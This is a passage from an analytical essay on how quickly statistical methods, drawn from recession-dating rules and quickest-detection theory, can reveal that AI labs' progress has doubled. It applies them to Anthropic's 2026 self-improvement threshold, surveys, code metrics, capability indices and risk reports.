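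He had checked for overfitting, because with so many candidate rules and only 15 recessions, some rules could have fitted the dates by luck. He tested whether the rules could "detect" 15 unrelated events, the deaths of US first ladies, and every rule failed, with errors that varied by more than 500 months. The test is good evidence that the link between recessions and the labour market is real. But it can't show that the thresholds are in the right place, and misplaced thresholds were the problem in 2024.

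In the 2026 edition, Michaillat deals with this by picking rules using data up to a cutoff date, scoring them on the next episode, and repeating the process for seven episodes. He compared 34 ways of choosing among rules that all had perfect records. The seven that favoured the earliest warnings finished in the last seven places, mostly because their rules reacted strongly to the 2023–24 slowdown. Choosing the rule that had reached certainty soonest worked best. If the same is true of AI, a milestone rule tuned to give the earliest possible signal on past data would be a poor choice.

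Revisions can also make a rule look more reliable than it was in real time. A data *vintage* is a series as it stood on a particular date, before later corrections. The January 2002 vintage of GDP gave no clear sign of a recession in 2001, but by the end of 2002 the revised figures showed GDP falling for three quarters in a row. The two-quarter rule catches that recession when tested on the revised figures, but someone using it in January 2002 would have missed it. Revisions can erase false alarms as well. The early GDP figures for 2022 met the two-quarter rule, but the second of the two falls is now a small rise, so a test on current figures would not count the rule's mistake.

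The solution is to test each rule on the data vintages its users would have had. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, did this with GDP figures from 1947 onward, as first published. They searched 4,356 indicators and 2,500 thresholds and found 137,457 combinations that identified all 12 recessions up to 2021 without error. The two they selected had an average delay of about three months. First-release GDP seems to contain enough information to identify past recessions.

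But Sikand and Zhang also tried choosing rules from shorter stretches of data. The rules they chose from data up to 2014 all detected the 2020 recession within a month and gave no false alarms. The rule they chose from data up to 2004 gave four false alarms over the next 21 years. Testing rules on the data as it was published at the time removes hindsight about later revisions, but someone who already knows when the recessions were can still pick the rule that fits them.

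The Sahm rule does well on the first count. Sahm tested it on real-time figures, and according to Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, statisticians revise past unemployment rates only once a year, when they update the seasonal adjustment. On the second count it is no better than the others, because Sahm proposed the 0.5-point threshold in 2019, when the earlier recessions were already known. A rule for AI milestones would face both problems. If adding new models or benchmarks to a capability index changes the old scores, a fair test needs the scores as they stood at the time. There are also no earlier AI-driven doublings on which to test a threshold.

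### The general theory of quickest detection

Statisticians have studied the trade-off between speed and false alarms in general terms, under the name *quickest detection*. The standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. Suppose that readings follow one known probability distribution before a change and another after it. Each reading has a log-likelihood ratio,

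LLR(t) = log(probability of the reading under the new regime ÷ its probability under the old regime),

which is positive if the reading fits the new regime better. The test adds these up, but never lets the total fall below zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + LLR(t)).

The test raises an alarm as soon as S > h, where h is a threshold chosen in advance. Without the floor at zero, S would fall far below zero during a long period of normal readings, and after a change it would have to climb back before the test could raise an alarm.

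In the simplest case, the readings vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1, and the change raises the average by 1. The log-likelihood ratio is then the reading's distance above the old average, minus one half. If four readings are 1.5, 0.2, 2.0 and 1.1 above the old average, their log-likelihood ratios are 1.0, −0.3, 1.5 and 0.6, and the successive values of S are 1.0, 0.7, 2.2 and 2.8. S equals the running total of the evidence minus the lowest value that total has reached. The Sahm indicator is similar, since it equals average unemployment minus that average's lowest recent value.

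After the change, each reading adds a fixed amount to S on average. This amount is the *information per observation*, and it measures how different the two regimes are. Therefore

mean delay ≈ h ÷ information per observation.

While the old regime lasts, the ratio of the two probabilities (before taking the logarithm) averages exactly 1, so evidence counted from any given period has at most an e^−h chance of ever adding up to h. Since a false run of evidence can begin in any period, the average time between false alarms is at least e^h periods.

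Raising the alarm threshold h lengthens the delay in proportion but makes false alarms exponentially rarer. For at least 100 periods between false alarms, h has to be the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. The delay is roughly h divided by the information per observation, which is *d*²/2 when the average shifts by *d* standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5, so the test takes about 9 periods to detect it. A shift of two gives 2, which shortens the delay to about 2.3 periods, or three in practice because an alarm can only follow a reading. A shift of half a standard deviation would take about 37. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises h to 6.9, which adds less than five periods to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation.

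How quickly a rule calls a turning point depends much more on the size of the change relative to the noise than on how cautious the test is. Consistent with this, NBER announced the collapse of 2020 with much less delay than the shallow start of the 2007–09 recession. The time between readings matters just as much as the size of the change. A delay of nine readings is nine months if they are monthly, but more than two years if they are quarterly.

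### What the theory assumes

These formulas hold only if the old regime is known, the new regime is known, and the observations are independent. Recession data violate all three assumptions to some extent, and AI data probably violate them more.

The old regime is estimated from past data, and the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a test designed for a shift of one standard deviation uses a baseline that is half a standard deviation too low. Normal readings then leave S unchanged on average instead of lowering it, and chance alone will push S past 4.6 about every 30 periods, so the guarantee of at least 100 periods between false alarms no longer holds. Anthropic's baseline for AI progress may cover as few as three model generations, which makes an error of this size hard to rule out.

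A wrong guess about the new regime slows detection. If the real shift is only half a standard deviation, the same test takes about 30 periods to detect it, and the readings look exactly like those from an unchanged process whose baseline was set too low. More readings can't separate the two explanations without better evidence about the baseline. Defining a milestone as a doubling fixes the size of the change to look for, but the theory also assumes that the change happens all at once. If progress speeds up gradually, the early readings contain little information, and the delay from the start of the change will be longer than the formula gives.

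Observations that depend on each other make the evidence look stronger than it is. Unemployment changes little from one month to the next, and successive AI models from the same lab share methods and often benchmarks. In the extreme case where readings came in identical pairs, the test would count each piece of evidence twice, so a threshold of 4.6 would protect against false alarms only as well as a threshold of 2.3 does with independent readings. The guaranteed average time between false alarms would drop from 100 periods to 20.

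## Measuring an AI research speedup, and how long a change takes to show

When an AI tool speeds up research, the effect appears first among the researchers who use it and only later in the company's models, which are the last to change. Researchers notice within days that they are getting more work done, and the extra code soon reaches the company's codebase. These early signs can be measured quickly, but they don't measure progress itself, and converting them into a progress multiple requires assumptions that are hard to check. The slope of a capability index is the closest measure to what Anthropic's milestone refers to, but it is also the slowest to change.

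### Asking the staff

A company can poll its researchers within days of giving them a new model. Todd reports that in February 2026 the median researcher at Anthropic felt twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6, and that in the March poll the figure was four times for Claude Mythos Preview. By autumn, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting that the company's internal models made them about twelve times as productive.

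It is hard to know how much of that rise is real. Anthropic asked fewer than 20 people about Opus 4.6 and 130 about Mythos Preview. METR reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the survey in it provided little evidence about risk, because of the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Successive polls may also misstate the trend, because people's work changes as the tools improve, and the factor by which they overstate their gains probably changes too.

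AI can increase a researcher's speed much more than the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week. If the dashboard matters little to the project, the researcher would never have built it by hand, and the gain in value is small. METR tried to measure speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about value gave median increases of between 1.4 and 2 times. For one of these questions, respondents also gave answers for other years, and the medians were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027.

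Even the value figures may be too high. Seven respondents gave answers of ten or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the organisation's earlier research on this kind of error. The sample is also limited, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and few respondents do the kind of work that a frontier lab does.

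That earlier research was a randomised trial. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on real tasks and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. AI made them about 20% slower, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster. The trial is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of AI, though it is still useful as a warning about self-reports.

A new trial could check what staff report today. METR began one in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably biased the measured speedup downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some developers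 now ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on any one task was no longer very informative. Because the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, this kind of trial will tend to understate the effect by more as the tools improve. METR (2026) has been exploring replacements, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

### Counting code

Code output shows a change almost as quickly as a survey does, and it does not depend on anyone's opinion. Anthropic counts the lines of code each engineer merges into the company's shared codebase per day. The figure was flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025, and reached eight times its 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality.

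Kwa asked what an eightfold rise in code implies about a researcher's total output, if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. The simplest version of his model is a Cobb-Douglas function in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else they do, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If *M* is the growth in code, *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and AI does nothing for the rest of the job, then

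researcher uplift = *M*^*β*.

With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. For the earlier quarters in the same series, the formula gives about 1.6 at the end of 2025, when code output was 2.5 times the baseline, and about 2.4 at the start of 2026, when it was 5.8 times the baseline.

Faster coding should help less if researchers cannot use more code without more ideas, so Kwa tested whether the estimated uplift depends on how code and other work combine. The test used a more general function that allows the two to be anything from near-complements, like left and right shoes, to near-substitutes, like butter and margarine. The estimate hardly changed, with an uplift of 2.75 if they are strong complements and 2.91 if they are good substitutes. This is because the growth in code equals the speedup per hour of coding multiplied by the change in hours spent coding. If the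 two are strong complements, researchers shift time away from coding, until it takes up perhaps 17% of their time. To produce eight times the code in so few hours, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, and the hours they save go into the rest of the job. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend up to 83% of their time coding, and a speedup of less than five is enough to explain the extra code. Kwa could also rule out the extreme case in which other work is a strict bottleneck, because code output could then have no more than doubled.

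He got lower figures, from 2.3 to 2.7, by assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code than with routine code. The figures could fall further if some of the code is padding. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI, and added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.8, near the middle of that range, real output grew only 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to around 2. Engineers may also write code of little value, or write it because it has become fun. In a reply to Kwa, one reader described something similar in product work, where a team could test ideas in code faster but found good ones about as often as before.

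Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, with the caveat that AI probably helps with other parts of the job too. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the simple formula would give 3.2. Kwa's estimate seems reasonable for mid-2026, but the argument gets weaker as the code multiple grows. Human reviewers can't read that much code, so it is hard to judge how much of it is padding.

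### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then looked into how staff carry out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude rated AI's role on a six-level scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level AI "leads", which means it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

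Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously. The index's figures come out fairly quickly, since Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the August figure on September 17.

An index that counts tasks above a threshold can jump even when ability rises smoothly, so the rise from 1% to 26% may not reflect a sudden change in what AI can do. Suppose "leading" means doing at least 80% of a task. If AI did 60% of every task in February, and between 65% and 85% in August with tasks spread evenly over that range, the index would rise from zero to 25% while AI's average contribution rose only from 60% to 75%. The index can also register progress late for the same reason. In February it was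 still below 1%, but Anthropic's researchers already reported a twofold gain and code output was several times its old level.

The index also doesn't convert easily into a speedup. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken people no time, and everything else had taken as long as before, labour uplift would be only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. But AI also helps with most of the rest, by amounts that the index doesn't record. In addition, one Claude model rates the work of another, so any shared blind spot about the quality of that work would affect the result.

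Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated the series and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data from a threshold measure is a weak basis for this projection, because such measures tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

### From labour to progress

Surveys and code counts estimate labour uplift, so their results must be converted into overall progress before they can be compared with the milestone. In Cotra's model, doubling overall progress takes a fourfold to ninefold labour uplift at first, and perhaps tenfold after several months at the higher pace.

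Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as more like giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day than like having ten times as many researchers. Ten people get less than ten times as much done as one because they have to coordinate, and Anthropic probably could not have achieved a tenfold uplift by hiring any number of people. She notes that the staff's own figure of about twelve is surprisingly close to what her model requires. The match mildly supports both numbers because neither was derived from the other, but both are rough enough that it could be luck.

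Other people's conversions differ widely. Kwa's threshold of about 3.5 comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who suggested that research speed might scale as labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Under that formula, doubling research speed with labour alone takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, and Kwa's own figure of 2.8 would give a speedup of about 1.8. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic put the required uplift at around 40. Depending on the threshold used, the same survey result can mean that the milestone has passed or that it is a long way off.

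The conversions do have one convenient property, which is that they shrink errors in the survey. By Cotra's square-root rule for turning labour into algorithmic progress, and with algorithms supplying half of past progress, a labour uplift of 12 gives a progress multiple of 2.2. If the staff are overstating their gains by a factor of two and the truth is 6, the multiple is still 1.7. (Both would be lower after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.)

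Analysts can also discount surveys too much. According to Todd, Greenblatt thought in the spring that the true labour uplift from Mythos Preview was closer to 1.6 than 4, which Todd took to imply about 1.2 times the old rate of progress. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The later index data suggested a larger speedup, though AI may not account for all of it.

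### The length of tasks

Capability tests on finished models give results later than any of these measures, but they measure progress much more directly. One of the best known is METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon used to double about every seven months. Anthropic says it now doubles about every four, which is 1.75 times as fast.

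METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that, because of limited capacity, measurements may come some time after a model's release and that METR may skip some releases entirely. Measurements of the strongest models are also very imprecise, because the test has few tasks long enough to challenge them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, so the uncertainty about one model covers over a year of progress even at the faster pace.

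The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that shifts all the horizons by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would, for example if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

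Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another way the slope could mislead. He estimated how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rises steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best Claude model's horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, so it passed through the easy stretch during the period when growth in task length seemed to accelerate. Some of that acceleration may therefore come from the measuring scale.

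Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving quickly and getting harder to measure, and they expect the measurement difficulties to grow.

### How many models it takes to see a new slope

A capability index such as the ECI avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks, so it doesn't run out of hard tasks when one benchmark does. An analyst estimates the rate of progress by fitting a straight line to the scores of successive models. How long a change in that rate takes to show depends on how precisely the analyst can estimate the slope from a few models.

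Suppose that *n* models come out at equal intervals of Δ years, and that each one's score differs from the underlying trend by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The standard error of the fitted slope, meaning its typical error, is

standard error = (σ/Δ) · √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1))).

Anthropic's index rose by about 15.5 points a year before the recent change. With a new model every two months, Δ is one sixth of a year. Nobody outside the company can measure σ properly, so we assume it is 3 points. Then σ/Δ is 18 points a year, and the errors are as follows.

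| Models on the new trend | Months from first to last | Standard error, points a year | As a multiple of the old slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25.5 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 4 | 12.7 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 6 | 8.0 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 8 | 5.7 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 10 | 4.3 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 12 | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 16 | 2.3 | 0.15 |

A doubling adds 15.5 points a year to the slope. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference counts as detectable once it exceeds two standard errors. With five models, the doubled slope is 2.7 standard errors above the old one, so it takes about eight months to detect the speedup. Even then, this test would miss a true doubling about a quarter of the time.

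Measuring the size of a speedup takes longer than detecting one. To apply a threshold of exactly two, an observer has to distinguish a multiple of 2.0 from, say, 1.7, a difference of only 4.65 points a year. That takes nine models, or sixteen months, and even then there is only a 50% chance that the difference will pass the two-standard-error test. For about eight months, then, an observer could be fairly sure that progress had sped up but not know whether the speedup had reached the milestone.

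The result depends on the assumed noise. With σ at 1.5 points instead of 3, a doubling would stand out after three models (four months), and a factor of 2.0 could be told apart from 1.7 after six (ten months). There are hints that the noise may be low. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two internal models on a graph of Anthropic's scores had the same dates as public models and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. But if these were versions of the same underlying model, as dprkay supposed, they would differ less than separately trained models do. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change at Epoch AI that gives each score a better-justified margin of error. This will help with noise from testing but can't remove noise from the models themselves, since a lab that happens to train an unusually large model will land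 above its trend however well the model is measured.

Testing more often reduces the slope's standard error less than testing over a longer period, because a slope is a rise divided by a length of time. If the models came monthly instead of every two months, nine of them would fit into the same eight months, but the standard error would fall only from 5.7 to 4.6. Nine models at two-month intervals would span sixteen months and bring it down to 2.3. The extra monthly models would help even less if they were closely related to the ones they came between.

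A change can be detected sooner under a stronger assumption. The formula lets the new trend start at any height, so a faster trend can be distinguished from a one-off jump. An analyst who knew the month the change began, and was sure there had been no jump, could start the new line where the old one ends. A doubling would then show after three models and six months. The quickest-detection tests do something similar and have the same weakness, which is that a single jump will look like a new trend.

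All of this treats the old slope as known, but it is also an estimate. A baseline from eight models three months apart, with the same noise, would have a standard error of about 12%. That alone puts an error of about ±0.24 on a multiple of 2, or nearly ±0.5 at two standard errors. More models on the new trend don't reduce this error, so nobody could ever reliably tell 2.0 from 1.7 with such a baseline. The real uncertainty seems to be about this large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's multiple at about 1.9 after roughly a year of faster progress, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

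### When earlier changes came to light

Recognizing earlier changes took, if anything, longer than these calculations suggest. Epoch AI took at least nineteen months to identify the April 2024 change in its index. The change was far from obvious at the time; Todd recalls people saying in early 2024 that progress from pretraining was stalling.

The date of that change is uncertain. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), puts it in mid or late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That would cut the minimum lag to between eleven and seventeen months, still more than the eight in the worked example. Part of the difference is surely that nobody was obliged to look. The worked example also assumes that the analyst already knows the old slope and where the new one starts, whereas Epoch AI had to find both from the data.

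The acceleration in task length took about as long to show. Epoch AI dates it to October 2024. In January 2026, fifteen months later, Cotra still thought it ambiguous whether recent doublings were faster than the long-run trend. That trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast only to 24. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March she described her software forecasts as much too conservative. Cotra follows these data closely and joined METR at about that time, so probably few people were much surer than she was.

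In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures of capability for acceleration, two years after the date it gives for the change. Three measures showed acceleration, and on those, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But on any single measure, several other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. This matches the formula's prediction that after two years the change would be clear but its size would still be uncertain.

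The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark in which a model gets five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and has no other tools. A single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch AI suggests that labs have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. It also notes that WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a break. The straight-line fit is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, and a body that required every measure to agree before declaring a speedup could wait a long time because one of them had too short a history. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so they may overstate how general the speedup was.

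### The break point around Mythos Preview

All these difficulties arose in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and tried to work out whether its own progress had sped up. The company fitted one line to its index before a chosen model and another from that model on. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Whether the speedup passed a threshold of two therefore depended on which of these models was chosen as the break.

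The old slopes are almost the same, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the new ones. With the later break point, the new slope depends almost entirely on the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, two months apart. With 3 points of noise, a slope from two models that close together has a standard error of about 25 points a year. The earlier break point adds one more model and roughly halves the error. On those figures, the multiple of 1.86 is only one standard error above no change, and 4.28 is about two. Two standard errors is the usual threshold for significance, but it assumes that the analyst chose the break point before seeing the data. An analyst who looks for the place where the line bends most will often find a large bend in pure noise.

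The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, made matters less clear. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, and it scored about one point above the company's old trend, within the error bars. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead of schedule. Because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, it did not count towards the trend of the company's best models. This is a reasonable convention for measuring the frontier, but it excluded the one new model that supported the view that nothing had changed. However, Mythos Preview could hardly have contributed much to Opus 4.7 in the nine days between the announcements, although Anthropic's staff had been using it for some time before then.

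The old slope had also changed. Anthropic's fit for Opus 4.7, which used the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, gave 13.6 points a year. Dividing 28.8 by 13.6 instead of 15.5 raises the multiple from 1.86 to 2.12, although the new slope might also have changed if the company had refitted it. So an adjustment to the baseline that few readers would notice can decide whether the milestone has been reached.

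Soon afterwards, Todd thought it was too early to tell. Mythos Preview was a single data point, and it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. A lab can't repeat a jump in size like that every two months. Anthropic had also been behind on Epoch AI's index and might have been catching up. When outsiders converted the Mythos Preview score to Epoch AI's scale, the model was roughly on the industry-wide trend, which had been steeper since 2024. The model could therefore represent six months of progress in two months for Anthropic without being unusual for the industry.

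The range of estimates narrowed as more models were included. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its late September report on Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate was about 1.7 in the report on a later Haiku model, and 1.9 once METR had included recent internal models. The internal scores are evidence against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a steeper trend is still possible. When dprkay refitted METR's graph, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also matched the data quite well. This complicates a duty that begins at a speedup of two. A jump plus a slope of 1.63 and a steady slope of 1.9 describe about the same amount of progress over the year, but they lead to different predictions for the next year, and only the steady slope is close to the threshold.

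Even if everyone agreed on the slope, its cause would still be uncertain. nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's index was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. In Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice and becoming four times as fast. On this reading, Anthropic's speedup might have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which helped Anthropic a year later than OpenAI, and not from AI doing research.

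Later scores should help to separate the two explanations. A switch to a better training method should change the slope once, followed by another straight line, while research that AI keeps speeding up should produce a line that keeps getting steeper. If the slope doubled again from about 29 points a year, the change would be so large that three or four models, or four to six months, might be enough to reveal it. If the slope rose by only 50%, the change would take about as long to notice as the first doubling did.

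## Anthropic's twofold threshold in 2026

Anthropic's current definition of its twofold threshold took effect on July 8, 2026. In August the company said publicly that it was still below the threshold. By early November it was warning investors that it might soon cross the threshold, and METR had concluded that Anthropic might already have crossed it by mid-July. Some of the best evidence about July became public only in November, so it matters who knew what at each date.

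### The definition and its revisions

Anthropic would count the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if there were a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The dispute is over the second condition.

An acceleration qualifies only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate of each of two baselines. The first is the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the second is the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

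Anthropic rewrote the definition in April to clarify what it meant by doubling the rate of progress, after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. In July, it revised the definition again to exclude cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, leaving overall progress at its old pace. Anthropic excluded these cases because the two effects might go on cancelling out. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate, and it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

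The July decision probably lengthens the declaration lag, because it ties the threshold to the slowest measure, the trend in the models themselves.

### What a crossing would change

Crossing the threshold would not require Anthropic to stop training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the company's earlier policy, it would stop training any AI that reached a particular threshold unless it could be certain the AI was safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because its competitors had made no such promise.

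The clearest new duty is outside review. It applies when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge whether they agree with the conclusions. Anthropic must then show each section of the report to at least one outside reviewer, removing nothing except for legal reasons. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. But the duty begins only when Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so a late conclusion also delays the review that might have corrected it.

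Anthropic has also made promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a model past the threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match their level of protection, even if that requires a delay. The company expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

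Most of the other measures are plans that Anthropic can carry out before any threshold is crossed. They include systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and ambitious security research projects, which the company had launched by April. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to meeting unilaterally, are much stricter. They call for security that could withstand the world's best-resourced attackers and for controls on insiders, including the chief executive.

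### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind define similar thresholds

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined a "critical" level of AI self-improvement as meeting either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a model generation's improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Requiring the pace to be sustained delays any finding that this indicator has been met, much as the NBER committee's duration criterion delays its declarations. At the lower "high" level, a model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would.

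Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a level for AI that has helped speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, but it does not specify how large the speedup must be. A separate level covers AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

A lab progressing at twice its old pace would therefore be on the edge of Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's fivefold indicator. It could arguably have reached Google DeepMind's first level. If all three companies announced that they had not crossed their thresholds, they would be ruling out quite different things.

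### February to May: the first risk report

Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and rated the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research as "very low". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the company's tests had become too easy for its models.

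In May, METR published a critical review. Besides its doubts about the survey, METR objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had come out since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

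By then Anthropic had also announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored above the company's earlier trend. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's technical report, Anthropic in April attributed the extra progress to advances by human researchers rather than to AI.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared stronger than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. Anthropic also said it saw signs that automated research was accelerating.

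Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the company's clearest tests no longer registered improvements. It added that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could demand an outside review of the report but had not done so. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, found "noticeably less conviction" in that rating than before.

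In August, readers could tell that Anthropic was less sure than it had been in February, but not how close it thought it was to the twofold threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed how much the company had disclosed, assuming it had not left out the worst without saying so.

On November 5, the public learned that the private version of the report was less definite about the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in it. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less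 than two".

The public statement was consistent with the private estimate. If Anthropic's best guess was just under two, and it thought that guess was probably high, "not yet" accurately summarized what it believed. But "not yet" would have been equally accurate at 1.3, and a reader would prepare differently for the two cases. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as quoted in Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

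### September to early November: the public estimates rise

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, which he defined loosely as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, had been the main driver of recent advances. Anthropic uses the same term to explain the threshold's purpose, but Amodei's definition could describe a speedup of any size, so his statement did not announce that the threshold had been crossed.

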